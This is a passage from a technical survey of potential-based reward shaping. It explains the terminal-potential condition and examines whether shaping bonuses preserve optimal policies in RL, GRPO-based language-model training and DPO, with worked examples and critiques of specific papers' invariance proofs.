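| g₁ | 0 | 1000 | 1000 | 0 |
| g₂ | 100 | 10 | 110 | 100 |

The better exit is g₂, but shaping makes the agent prefer g₁. With discounting, the comparison is between 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so shaping reverses the optimum whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Practical discount factors are nearly always far above that.

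A KL penalty makes the condition stricter, because the terminal potential can change the optimal policy without changing which exit is better. Suppose there are two exits, with rewards 0 and 1 and terminal potentials 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives the exits equal probability, and β and γ are both 1. Shaping reduces the second exit's advantage from 1 to 0.5. An agent that only maximises reward would still choose the second exit, but under the regularised objective the probability of that exit falls from 73 to 62 per cent.

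This does not contradict the 1999 theorem. In the theorem's setting, an agent that reaches a goal stays there forever, and if the goal's potential is c, shaping adds γc − c to the reward at every later step. The discounted sum of these terms is −γ^T c, which exactly cancels the boundary term. A program that ends the episode on arrival omits these terms, so the boundary term remains.

Grześ's remedy is to set Φ(s_T) = 0 for whatever state the episode stops in. The shaping reward on the last step is then −Φ(s_{T−1}), which cancels the potential the agent has accumulated. Two similar rules do not work in general. In earlier work, Grześ had proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but that leaves γ^{T−1} Φ(s_{T−1}) in the total, which depends on the second-to-last state. Giving all terminal states the same non-zero potential c works when γ = 1, but otherwise leaves γ^T c, which depends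 on episode length. With γ = 0.9 and c = 10, stopping after 5 steps adds a bonus of 5.9 and stopping after 10 adds 3.5, so the agent gains from finishing early.

The rule also applies to time limits. If a run cuts an episode off after 1,000 steps, the last state counts as terminal for that episode and needs a potential of 0. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

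Setting the terminal potential to 0 can hinder exploration in tasks where only reaching a goal is rewarded (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023, *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*). All episodes from the same start that miss the goal then have the same return, however close they came, so the total reward gives the agent no lasting reason to explore near the goal. Cipollone and colleagues therefore keep the non-zero terminal potential and train two learners at once. One learns from the shaped reward and chooses the actions, while the other learns from the original reward on the same experience. The second learner supplies the final policy, so the bias from the non-zero terminal potential affects only which data it sees. To converge to the original optimum, the second learner must use an off-policy algorithm, which can learn about one policy from another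 policy's actions.

With several agents, shaping should preserve the Nash equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing only its own behaviour. Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based shaping does this in games without a fixed end. Grześ shows that the terminal condition matters here too. In a two-step game with final states worth 10, −10 and 9, a large enough potential on the −10 state creates an equilibrium that leads to that state.

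### Potentials that depend on actions or on time

A potential over states can encode that a state is good, but not directly that an action is good. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) therefore extended the potential to state-action pairs, with the bonus γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a). The sum of the bonuses still telescopes, but the shift in Q-values now depends on the action: Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a). Anyone who derives a policy from the learned values must first add Φ(s,a) back.

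Suppose two actions are worth 5 and 4, and an adviser favors the first by assigning them potentials of 3 and 0. The learned values converge to the true values minus the potentials, which gives 2 and 4. An agent that chose by the learned values alone would take the second action, even though the advice was correct. Adding the potentials back restores the values to 5 and 4.

A potential can also change during training, for instance as the learner's estimate of a state's value improves. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that the optimal policies stay the same if the bonus is γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s), where the subscript marks the version of the potential used at that time. The value of Φ(s) used on arrival in s must also be the value subtracted on departure. If Φ(s) is 2 on arrival, and a program updates it to 5 before departure and subtracts the new value, passing through s lowers the total reward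 by 3 at γ = 1, and the agent has a reason to avoid it. The potentials must also stay bounded, and the terminal condition still applies.

Bahrpeyma explains how common training software can break this pairing. Many algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and reuse them later. If an algorithm recomputes the arrival term with the newest potential but keeps the old departure term, the sum no longer telescopes. Recomputing both terms with the newest potential restores the fixed form for that moment, but training then runs on a series of slightly different tasks, and the theorem does not cover whether it converges.

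The guarantee also weakens when the potential depends on the learner's internal state, such as its network weights. Bahrpeyma argues that any invariance then holds for an enlarged process that includes those weights, which does not imply that the optimal policies in the original environment stay the same.

### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

People often find it easier to say which actions they prefer than to write down a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to convert such advice into a potential automatically. Their method combines the two extensions above by learning a potential Φ_t(s,a) from the adviser's rewards while the agent trains, and adding the differences in potential to the agent's reward. They argued that if Φ starts at zero, the optimal policy stays the same with no correction.

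Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in the proof. The proof set the shift in the Q-values to the initial potential Φ₀, which is zero, but this is correct only for the first state and action of the run. At time t, the shift is the current potential Φ_t, which by then differs across actions because of the advice.

In practice, the problem comes from the method's update rule, which trains Φ towards Φ(s,a) = −advice + γΦ(s′,a′). Once Φ converges, the difference γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) equals the advice on average. The agent then receives roughly the adviser's original reward, which the conversion was supposed to replace because adding it directly can change the optimal policy.

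Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and an adviser who rewarded moves away from it. Over 50 runs, the agent with the converted advice never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. Adding Φ_t back to the Q-values fixed this. But with a good adviser, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. The potential kept growing more negative for the recommended moves, so the correction subtracted more than the earlier shaping rewards had added.

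Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward. The agent learns ordinary Q-values, adds a weighted advice term when it chooses an action, and reduces the weight to zero during training. It found the optimal route despite bad advice, and with good advice it beat the unaided learner on a larger grid and on balancing a pole on a cart. These results somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the experimenters tuned the speed of the reduction separately for good and bad advice, which a user who doesn't know the quality of the advice cannot do. The guarantee also holds only in the limit, once the weight is zero and the agent has had enough further training to unlearn the advice.

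### Taking exploration bonuses back

Exploration bonuses, or intrinsic rewards, give an agent extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states. They usually depend on the agent's whole history, so they rarely have the form of a potential difference, and they can change the optimal policy. In one known failure, an agent stops to watch a screen of random images because it can never predict the next one.

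*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) derives a condition that covers such bonuses. For an episode of N steps, the expected value of γ^{N−t}Φ_N − Φ_t must not depend on the action at time t. This holds when the terminal potential Φ_N is zero and Φ_t does not depend on the current action, and also when both terms depend on the action but the dependence cancels.

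Their first conversion, PBIM, uses such a cancellation. The agent receives its exploration bonuses F₀, F₁ and so on as usual until the last step, when it receives

−Σ γ^{n+1−N} F_n, summed over all earlier steps n.

After discounting, this deduction cancels all the bonuses the agent collected, so they total zero in every episode. The conversion only requires each bonus to be what the paper calls "future-agnostic", meaning that it does not depend on actions the agent takes after receiving it. Otherwise, a later action could change the deduction for a bonus the agent has already received. Most exploration bonuses meet this requirement. The main exception is "empowerment", which rewards states according to what the agent could do next.

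Generalized reward matching (GRM) lets the developer choose when to subtract each bonus. The program may subtract it after a fixed delay or in parts, as long as it subtracts each bonus exactly once in total and never before adding it. Immediate subtraction cancels the bonus, and subtracting everything at the end of the episode gives PBIM. The discounted total of bonuses and subtractions is zero for every episode, so GRM and PBIM also leave a KL-regularised optimum unchanged if the policy may depend on the same history as the bonus.

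In small grid worlds, the conversions kept agents from settling on inferior policies and sometimes sped up training. They did much worse in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long episodes and very rare rewards. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared them with an ordinary exploration bonus in that game. PBIM never scored a point. Its final deduction contains the factor 1/γ^{N−1}, which is about 23,000 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, and a penalty that large ruins learning. This problem would not arise at γ = 1. GRM worked best with a one-step delay but still did worse than the unmodified bonus. PIES began well, but its performance fell as its weight approached zero halfway through training, and it never recovered.

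The 2025 paper's method, ADOPS, corrects the bonus only when the bonus would change the agent's preference. If an action is worse than the current policy by the task reward, ADOPS lowers the action's bonus until it is also worse overall. If the action is at least as good, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary to keep it at least as good overall. The total bonus can therefore depend on what the agent does, which no potential-based method allows. ADOPS can still preserve the optimal policy because it uses information about the particular environment. The proof requires accurate value estimates and a training algorithm that settles only on stable policies, roughly those that no single changed action would improve.

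All versions of ADOPS beat the earlier conversions in the game. A variant that phases in the correction during training showed the clearest gain over the ordinary bonus. But ADOPS preserves only which actions are best, not how much better they are, so it would generally change the optimal policy of an RLHF objective.

### The destination and the path

The theorem compares only optimal policies, so it does not imply that shaping speeds up learning or that two runs stopped early will end with the same policy. Wiewiora (2003) shows why in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, using an equivalence for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects an entry after each step.

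Take two learners. The first receives shaping rewards and starts with the table Q₀(s,a). The second receives no shaping but starts with Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s). Suppose both go through the same step from s to s′ with reward r, and that their tables have changed by the same amounts so far. The first learner's correction is proportional to

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a).

The second learner has no shaping terms, but its table entries for s′ and s are higher by Φ(s′) and Φ(s), which adds the same γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its correction. The two learners' corrections are therefore equal, and by induction they stay equal throughout training. The tables differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state, so any rule that depends only on differences between action values, such as picking the best action or sampling from a softmax, gives the same action probabilities for both.

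In this setting, a fixed potential works as an initial guess about how good each state is. Training eventually overwrites the guess, but a run that stops too soon still reflects it. Suppose an agent chooses between a left and a right door, each leading to a room from which the next move ends the episode. Leaving the left room gives a reward of 0 and leaving the right room gives 1, but the designer mistakenly gives the left room a potential of 5 and everything else 0. Let γ = 1, and let each update fully replace the old estimate, starting from zero. After one episode through each door, the left door has an estimate of 5 and the right door 0, so the agent prefers left. In the first episode through the left door, it also learns an estimate of −5 for leaving the left room. After a second episode through each door, the estimates for the doors are 0 and 1, and the agent prefers right. Going right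 is the optimal policy throughout, but whether the agent has found it depends on when training stops.

A potential close to the optimal value function can make learning much faster. If Φ(s) equals the optimal value of each state, the expected shaped reward is zero for the best action and negative for every other, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. Ng and colleagues reported substantial reductions in learning time with potentials built from distances and subgoals. In one of their tests, an agent crossed a grid on which 80 per cent of moves went as intended. The potential was minus a rough estimate of the steps remaining, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A potential that is a poor estimate can slow learning. Wiewiora cites results that a learner whose initial values are too low may need time exponential in the size of the problem to reach a goal, whereas optimistic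 values reduce this to polynomial time in deterministic environments.

The benefit is less certain with large neural networks, where the exact equivalence no longer applies. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found only marginal gains in convergence speed when training a humanoid robot to walk. Bahrpeyma describes an experiment by Müller and Kudenko (2025) in which adding a constant to the potential measurably changed how well shaping worked in deep reinforcement learning, although in theory the constant does not change the optimal policy.

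## Shaping rewards for language models trained by reinforcement learning

In a grid world, many routes lead to the same square, and a potential-based bonus must give all of them the same total. A language model's state, by contrast, is the prompt plus every token written so far, so two different responses never reach the same state, and each finished response is its own terminal state. A developer can therefore write any bonus on responses as a potential difference, including bonuses that change the target policy.

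### Every bonus has the potential form

Take any response-level bonus b(x,y). Give the prompt and every unfinished text a potential of 0, and give each finished response the potential Φ(x,y) = b(x,y). With γ = 1, the usual choice in RLHF, the shaping rewards for a response add up to

Φ(x,y) − Φ(x) = b(x,y) − 0 = b(x,y).

The earlier example with three responses gave response A a bonus of 1. This bonus is potential-based shaping with Φ(A) = 1 and every other potential equal to 0, yet it raises A's probability under the optimal policy from 0.179 to 0.372.

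Any bonus on single tokens can be written in potential form the same way, by defining the potential of each text as the sum of the bonuses collected on the way to it. This sum is well defined because only one path leads to each text. The proof that other kinds of bonus can change the optimal policy requires two paths with the same endpoints but different totals, and no such pair exists when text is generated from a prompt.

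Shaping is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged only under the terminal condition in the previous section, which requires Φ to be 0 for every finished response or, when γ = 1, at least the same for every finished response to a given prompt. If the terminal potential is 0 and γ = 1, shaping adds −Φ(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x, a shift that depends only on the prompt.

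For example, suppose the potential is an estimate of the chance that the response will end in a correct answer, and it starts at 0.3 for the prompt. In one response, the potential changes to 0.5, then 0.2, then 0.7 before the response ends. The four shaping rewards are 0.2, −0.3, 0.5 and −0.7, which add up to −0.3. In a shorter response, the potential changes only once, to 0.6, before the response ends. The two shaping rewards are 0.3 and −0.6, which also add up to −0.3.

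Proofs for processes that never end do not carry over to text. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model's scores of an agent's progress as the potential. It proves that even badly wrong scores leave the set of optimal policies unchanged, assuming that the process never ends and γ is below 1, so the discounted potential goes to zero. But the paper's numerical check uses a task that ends, in which the agent moves from a first state to a second and then to a goal, for a discounted reward of 0.9 at γ = 0.9. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the infinite-horizon formula gives a shaped value of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, but the paper reports 0.71. The difference of 0.81 is γ² times the goal's potential, which remains because the task ends there.

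The optimal policy stayed the same in all four tests, but a potential of −5 at the goal and 0 elsewhere would change it. Reaching the goal would then be worth −3.15, while moving between the first two states forever would be worth about −0.47. That task has one terminal state, whereas a prompt has one for each possible response.

### What GRPO can learn from shaping

GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in most of the work below, samples a group of responses to one prompt and gives each response a single reward R_i. It then computes an advantage,

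A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

and makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

In GRPO, shaping with a zero terminal potential changes the reward R_i of every response in the group by −Φ(x). The mean changes by the same amount and the standard deviation stays the same, so the advantages don't change. The shaping term therefore preserves the optimum only because it has no effect on training. For example, four responses with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 have advantages of 1, −1, −1 and 1, and these advantages stay the same if shaping lowers every reward by 0.3.

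This gives a simple check on published claims. If a term in the response's total reward changes GRPO's advantages, it must differ between responses to the same prompt. The telescoping proof then does not show that the term preserves the optimum, although another argument might.

Valid shaping can help only when different tokens in a response receive different credit. In *TACO* (2026), a paper on models that use tools, Feng, Wu and colleagues explain that plain GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a useless step in a correct response gets as much credit as the decisive one. Other algorithms can credit a token with the rewards from that point onwards. For a token chosen in state s, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s) whichever token the policy picks, so the token's credit changes from R to R − Φ(s).

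Subtracting a number that depends only on the state leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, and can make the gradient much less noisy if Φ(s) is close to the average reward of responses that continue from s. This requires crediting each token with the full sum of rewards from that token onward. If a program credits each token with only its own shaping reward, the telescoping argument no longer applies. The third token in the example above then keeps its 0.5, and the deduction of 0.7 falls entirely on the token that ends the response.

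GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a separate problem for terms that vary between responses. A developer may give such a term a small weight to limit its influence, but the division can cancel that weight. Suppose four responses are all correct, and an added quality score changes their rewards to 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. With a much smaller weight, the rewards might be 0.995, 0.996, 0.997 and 0.998, but the advantages would be the same. A small weight limits the term's influence only in groups where the original rewards also differ.

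### The Thinking Reward Model

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, add a quality score of this kind when training models on mathematics and science questions. A verifier, a program that checks final answers, gives r_v = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so a clear argument and a rambling one get the same reward if they reach the same answer. The quality score comes from their Thinking Reward Model, which scores the reasoning itself. They trained it on about 103,000 pairs of reasoning texts, all with correct answers. Another language model had judged which text in each pair was better organised, more concise and sounder in its individual steps.

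The combined reward is

r = r_v · (1 − α + α · sigmoid(r_t)),

where r_t is the thinking score, the sigmoid is the logistic function σ, and α = 0.2. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1, depending on its reasoning.

Their theorem states that this reward preserves the set of policies that are optimal for the verifier alone. For the proof, they define the potential of each partly written response as its thinking score if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The intermediate potentials cancel, and they set the score of the bare prompt to 0. The last line of their derivation leaves a total of

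γ^T × (thinking score of the finished response, if correct).

The paper presents this as a convenience because it never requires scoring unfinished text. But the surviving bonus is the terminal potential, and the theorem holds only if that potential is the same for every response. The second half of the proof uses the Bellman equation and again omits this terminal condition. Setting the terminal potential to 0 would have made the total 0 for every response, and the thinking score would have had no effect on GRPO.

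The proposed potential also uses information that the state does not contain. Most unfinished texts can still lead to either a right or a wrong answer, so the text so far does not determine correctness.

A second theorem in the paper depends on the bonus not being valid shaping. It gives a lower bound on the improvement from one training step. Part of that bound grows with the variance of the thinking reward's advantage across actions, which is 0 for shaping with a zero terminal potential. The method is meant to make the model prefer some correct responses to others, and a reward that preserved the whole set of optimal policies could not do that.

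The optimal policies under the combined reward are a subset of those under the verifier alone, assuming an unrestricted policy class, no KL penalty, and at least one correct response to each prompt. Every policy that always answers correctly is optimal under the verifier alone. Any correct response still earns more than any wrong one under the combined reward, so the best policies still always answer correctly, but they must also choose the correct responses with the highest thinking score.

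With a KL penalty, there is only one optimal policy, and the thinking reward changes it. If β = 0.2 and the reference policy answers correctly 10 per cent of the time, the optimal policy under the verifier alone is correct 94.3 per cent of the time. If every correct response has a sigmoid score of 0.5, its reward falls from 1 to 0.9, and the optimal policy's accuracy falls to 90.9 per cent. When the scores differ, the optimal policy also shifts probability among the correct responses. For example, if two correct responses have equal reference probabilities and sigmoid scores of 0.5 and 0.9, they are equally likely under the verifier alone, but the second has 60 per cent of their total probability under the combined reward.

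Even without a KL penalty, a limited model can give up accuracy for better thinking scores. Compare two policies that such a model might be able to reach, at α = 0.2:

| Accuracy | Average sigmoid score of correct responses | Verifier reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.810 |
| 85% | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.98 = 0.833 |

The first policy scores higher on the verifier, and the second scores higher on the combined reward. If the most accurate policy available has accuracy p, its combined reward is at least (1 − α)p. No policy's combined reward exceeds its accuracy, so the policy with the highest combined reward must have an accuracy of at least (1 − α)p. At α = 0.2, it is at least 80 per cent as accurate as the most accurate policy. This guarantee holds for any policy class when there is no KL penalty, and it requires no potentials.

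Zhang, Li and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested each on ten benchmarks. Compared with GRPO on the verifier alone, the thinking reward raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 3.9 points on science and general reasoning and by 2.0 to 3.8 points on mathematics. Accuracy was higher in 29 of the 30 comparisons and 0.2 points lower in the other. Training took about 11 per cent more GPU time. Using an existing model for scoring reasoning in the same formula also raised all six averages, but by less.

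One likely reason for the gains is that better-organised reasoning is more often correct. Using the thinking score to pick the best of 16 responses from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 44.7 to 64.0 per cent. The score also gives GRPO a training signal when every response in a group is correct, so that the verifier's advantages are all 0. Both explanations require the bonus to differ between responses, so the gains support the method but not the invariance proof.

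### When the training reward differs from the proved one

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, give a correct invariance proof but train on a different reward. They teach models to consider a question from several people's perspectives, such as those of a student, a teacher and a parent. During GRPO, the reward is

δR_acc + (1 − δ)R_div,

where R_acc measures accuracy, R_div measures the variety of the writing, and δ is a weight between 0 and 1.

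In the proof, R_div is a potential difference at each token, with Φ(s_T) = 0. The diversity term therefore adds −(1 − δ)Φ(s₀) to the discounted total for every response, so it cannot affect which policy is best. But in training, R_div is the average of eight measurements of the finished text, including the ratio of distinct words to total words and the variation in sentence length. Two responses to the same prompt will usually have different scores, so the training reward does not have the form used in the proof.

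When all the responses in a group are equally accurate, GRPO's advantages are 0 and learning stalls. In another derivation in the same appendix, Wang and colleagues show that the diversity reward can restore a learning signal if it varies within the group. The reward in their invariance proof is the same total for every response in the group, so it could not do this.

The diversity reward also differs from the thinking reward by applying to wrong answers. If every response in a group is wrong, the thinking reward gives them all 0, so the group provides no learning signal. The diversity reward makes the most varied wrong answer more likely. Reducing the diversity weight doesn't weaken this effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

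The results are what one would expect from a reward that changes the objective. Adding the diversity reward to GRPO raised diversity scores in all 24 comparisons, which covered four models and six data sets. Accuracy rose in 22 and averaged about one point higher, but one model lost roughly 2.5 points on each of two data sets. The average response also shrank from 850 to 658 words. The diversity reward may have contributed, since longer texts repeat more words and so tend to have a lower share of distinct ones.

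MeRLa, the method in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, has a different problem. A small neural network takes numerical representations of the prompt and the finished response and outputs one number, Φ(x,y). MeRLa multiplies this number by 0.3 and adds it to the reward. As the first section explained, the paper's invariance theorem sets no condition on the last potential, so writing Φ(x,y) as a sum of potential differences over tokens does not restrict the network.

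MeRLa's training includes a "conservation loss", which penalises the network for departing from the potential form. The paper reports a final value of 0.0034 and treats it as evidence that the bonus barely affects the optimal policy. But if the token potentials can take any values, the potential form fits every bonus exactly, including one that drastically changes the optimal policy. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee is exact only when this loss is 0, but without a terminal condition, even that would not be enough. The loss may still be useful as a regulariser, since performance fell by about 3.2 per cent without it.

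Another part of the training objective teaches the shaped reward to separate preferred responses from rejected ones. A bonus with a zero terminal potential would add the same total to both responses' rewards, so it would cancel out of this comparison and could not be learned from it. Such a bonus would also have no effect on GRPO, which the main experiments use. But adding MeRLa to GRPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, from 84.3 to 90.8 per cent, and accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 44.5 to 53.4 per cent.

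The experiments set β to 0.004, which makes the optimal policy very sensitive to the bonus. If Φ is 0.1 higher for one response than for another, the bonus raises the first response's reward by 0.03 relative to the second's. Under the closed form for the optimal policy, this multiplies the odds of the first response relative to the second by about 1,800.

The paper also concludes from its theorem that the bonus cannot reduce expected performance. Even a valid invariance proof would not support that conclusion, because it would cover only the optimal policy.

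### Shaping with its conditions stated

*Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions for using its model as a potential. At each token, the model estimates how much of the response remains. If n tokens remain, its target value is −(1 − γⁿ), which is between −1 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the target is −0.63 when 100 tokens remain and −0.10 when 10 remain.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways to use the length model's values in reinforcement learning. A developer can add a length penalty to the objective, which changes what the policy should do. Or the developer can use the values as a potential, which preserves the original objective under three conditions. The shaping term and the total reward must use the same discount factor, the length model must stay fixed while the policy trains, and the potential must be 0 at the end of the response. If a token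 then reduces the expected remaining length from 100 tokens to 10, its immediate shaping reward is about 0.54, but the total shaping reward for the response still depends only on the prompt. The researchers did not run reinforcement learning with this potential, so they have no evidence yet on whether it speeds up training.

The condition on the discount factor is easy to break. Suppose a program adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at every token, with γ below 1, but adds up the rewards without discounting. The shaping total is then

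−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s_T) − (1 − γ) × (sum of the potentials of the unfinished texts after the prompt).

Setting Φ(s_T) to 0 removes the middle part, but the last part still depends on the path. If every unfinished text has a potential of 0.5 and γ = 0.99, each extra token lowers the total reward by 0.005, so 400 extra tokens lower it by 2. The length model's potentials are negative, so the same error would reward the policy for every extra token, although the potential is meant to mark progress towards the end. The opposite error, discounting the rewards but adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s), reverses both effects.

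With RLHF's usual γ of 1, the length model's target is 0 for every text. The method can still be useful in this setting because the potential can be any fixed function. The length model can keep its own discount factor as long as the γ that multiplies Φ(s′) in the shaping term is 1.

TACO, a method by Feng and colleagues, trains models that answer questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. To value a tool call, the training program makes the model answer just before the call and again after it has reasoned about the result. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. The value of the call is the second score minus the first, so a call that corrects a wrong answer is worth 2 and one that makes a correct answer wrong is worth −2.

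This value has the form of a potential difference with γ = 1, and they prove the standard invariance theorem with a terminal potential of 0. But they call the result a "soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee", because training applies the value to whole responses after group normalisation, and the extra answers only approximate the value of a state.

A terminal potential of 0 would subtract the second score at the end of the response, but TACO omits this deduction, which is another reason for caution. A response that is right both before and after the call therefore gets 0, while one that is wrong before and right after gets 2, although both end with the correct answer. This could encourage the model to leave a problem unsolved until it has used the tool. TACO gives this part of the training signal a weight of 0.15, compared with 1 for the final answer. It applies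 the weight after normalisation, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not cancel it.

TACO also assigns credit to separate parts of a response. For example, if the model already had the right answer before the call, the code and the reasoning after it get no credit for the final answer. Across 12 benchmarks, TACO averaged 68.1 per cent, compared with 63.7 per cent for the best earlier agent of the same kind. On a subset of five, the full method scored 72.0 per cent, compared with 70.0 without the separate credit and 67.5 when the difference between the two scores was replaced with their sum. The sum lets the model raise its reward by writing its answer early, because that answer counts twice, whereas an early answer raises both scores equally and so cancels out of the difference.

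## Response-level bonuses inside the DPO comparison

Adding a bonus for response A to the RLHF reward makes A more likely under the optimal policy, but adding the same bonus to A's implicit reward inside the DPO loss makes A less likely. RLHF takes the reward as given and moves the policy towards responses with a high reward. DPO fits the policy to the annotators' choices, so if a bonus already accounts for some of A's wins, the policy has to account for fewer of them.

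### The minimiser and its sign

A response-level bonus b(x,y) is a fixed number that a response carries whether it wins or loses. If Δ is again the implicit reward of y_w minus that of y_l, the loss with the bonus added is

−E log σ(Δ + b(x,y_w) − b(x,y_l)).

As in plain DPO, the average loss on a pair is lowest when the model's preference probability equals the true one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means that for any two responses y₁ and y₂,

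(implicit reward of y₁ − implicit reward of y₂) + b(x,y₁) − b(x,y₂) = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂).

The implicit reward must therefore equal r − b, up to a constant for each prompt, and the policy that minimises the loss is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) − b(x,y))/β).

If the developer subtracts the bonus inside the loss, b changes sign and the minimiser is proportional to π_ref exp((r + b)/β). This is also the RLHF optimum when the developer adds b to the reward. In the earlier example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, a bonus of 1 for A has these effects:

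| Use of the bonus | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus (π*) | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Added inside the DPO loss | 0.074 | 0.329 | 0.597 |
| Subtracted inside the DPO loss | 0.372 | 0.223 | 0.405 |
| Added to the reward in RLHF | 0.372 | 0.223 | 0.405 |

If annotators prefer response B to response A in 73 per cent of comparisons, this corresponds to a reward gap of 1, so plain DPO makes B's implicit reward 1 higher than A's. If the loss adds a bonus of 1 to A, B's implicit reward must be 2 higher than A's before the bonus to give the same 73 per cent. The developer then uses the policy without the bonus, so A is less likely than it would have been under plain DPO.

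The gradient shows the same thing during training. Each comparison's gradient is scaled by σ(−(Δ + b(x,y_w) − b(x,y_l))), the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong outcome. At the start, when Δ = 0, this factor is 0.5 for every comparison in plain DPO. With the bonus added, it is 0.27 for comparisons that A wins and 0.73 for those that A loses.

### Which bonuses leave the DPO target unchanged

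A bonus b that depends only on the prompt cancels in the difference b(x,y_w) − b(x,y_l). The loss then equals the plain DPO loss for every policy, so the gradients and the training run are also the same. Any other response-level bonus changes the policy that minimises the loss, because it multiplies π* by a factor proportional to exp(−b/β), which varies between responses to the same prompt when b does.

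This dichotomy relies on the same assumptions under which DPO and RLHF share an optimum: Bradley-Terry labels, unlimited data, full support and an unrestricted policy class. It also requires b and β to stay fixed during training.

A response-level term cannot make DPO training easier and also preserve the target. In reinforcement learning, potential-based shaping can do both by giving different credit to different tokens. The DPO loss uses only one total for each response, so shaping that meets the terminal-potential condition cancels. A response-level term affects a DPO run only if it differs between the two responses of at least one compared pair, and that difference changes the best implicit reward gap for the pair.

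The second half of the dichotomy has one exception. If annotators compare only A with B, a bonus for C never enters the loss, so it changes nothing. Even without the bonus, the DPO minimiser is not unique, because the comparisons require B to be 1.63 times as likely as A but let C have any share of the probability. If annotators also compare B with C, a chain of comparisons connects all three responses, and a bonus for C does change the target.

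A theorem in *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) about preference data from biased annotators shows that adding a function to the reward doesn't change the loss if the function has the same value for both responses in every compared pair. When a data set has only one pair per prompt, this leaves the rewards of nearly all possible responses undetermined. A bonus that differs between the two responses in a pair still changes their relative odds.

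### A teacher's value function as the bonus

Teacher Value-based Knowledge Distillation (TVKD) adds a term of this kind and comes with a proof that the optimal policy stays the same. Kwon, Ko and colleagues designed it in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2025) to train a small student model with help from a larger teacher already trained with DPO. The labels in a preference data set show which response won but not by how much, and the teacher is meant to supply that information.

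The method starts from the teacher's logits, the raw scores that a softmax turns into token probabilities. It treats the logit Q(s,a) of token a after text s as the value of choosing that token, and defines the value of the text as

V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/β),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The shaping term for a token that turns text s into s′ is ψ = V(s′) − V(s). For each response, the loss subtracts α times the sum of these terms from the implicit reward, and α sets the strength of the teacher's influence.

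The invariance lemma states that adding ψ to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In Appendix C.2, Kwon and colleagues sum the terms along a response and get V(final state) − V(first state). They write that this difference depends "only on the start and end states, not on the specific actions taken". But each finished response is its own end state, as the previous section explained, so the end state depends on the tokens chosen.

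The next step of the proof has the same problem. It gives the shaped value of an action as the original value plus V(s′) − V(s), and concludes that the ranking of actions stays the same. But s′ contains the token the model has just chosen. If two tokens have original values of 1 and 1.5 and lead to texts with V = 3 and V = 2, then by this formula their shaped values are 4 − V(s) and 3.5 − V(s), and the order reverses. Kwon and colleagues give the same justification in their conference slides, where they stress that V depends on the state, not the action.

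Since the value of the prompt is the same for both responses, it cancels from the comparison. The values of the finished responses remain, and the loss becomes

−E log σ(Δ − α[V(x,y_w) − V(x,y_l)]).

This is DPO with a subtracted bonus b = αV(x,y). Its minimiser is proportional to π_ref exp((r + αV(x,y))/β), so the student moves towards responses whose finished text has a high value under the teacher. The loss in the main text omits π_ref, which is equivalent to using a uniform reference policy. A version in the appendix includes π_ref and uses the same bonus.

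The lemma requires the teacher's value to be the same for every finished response to a prompt. The derivation of the loss sets the optimal value function to 0 at the end of a response but doesn't do the same for the teacher's value function. If the teacher's final value were also 0, the shaping terms would add up to −V(x) for both responses and cancel, so TVKD would be plain DPO and α would have no effect.

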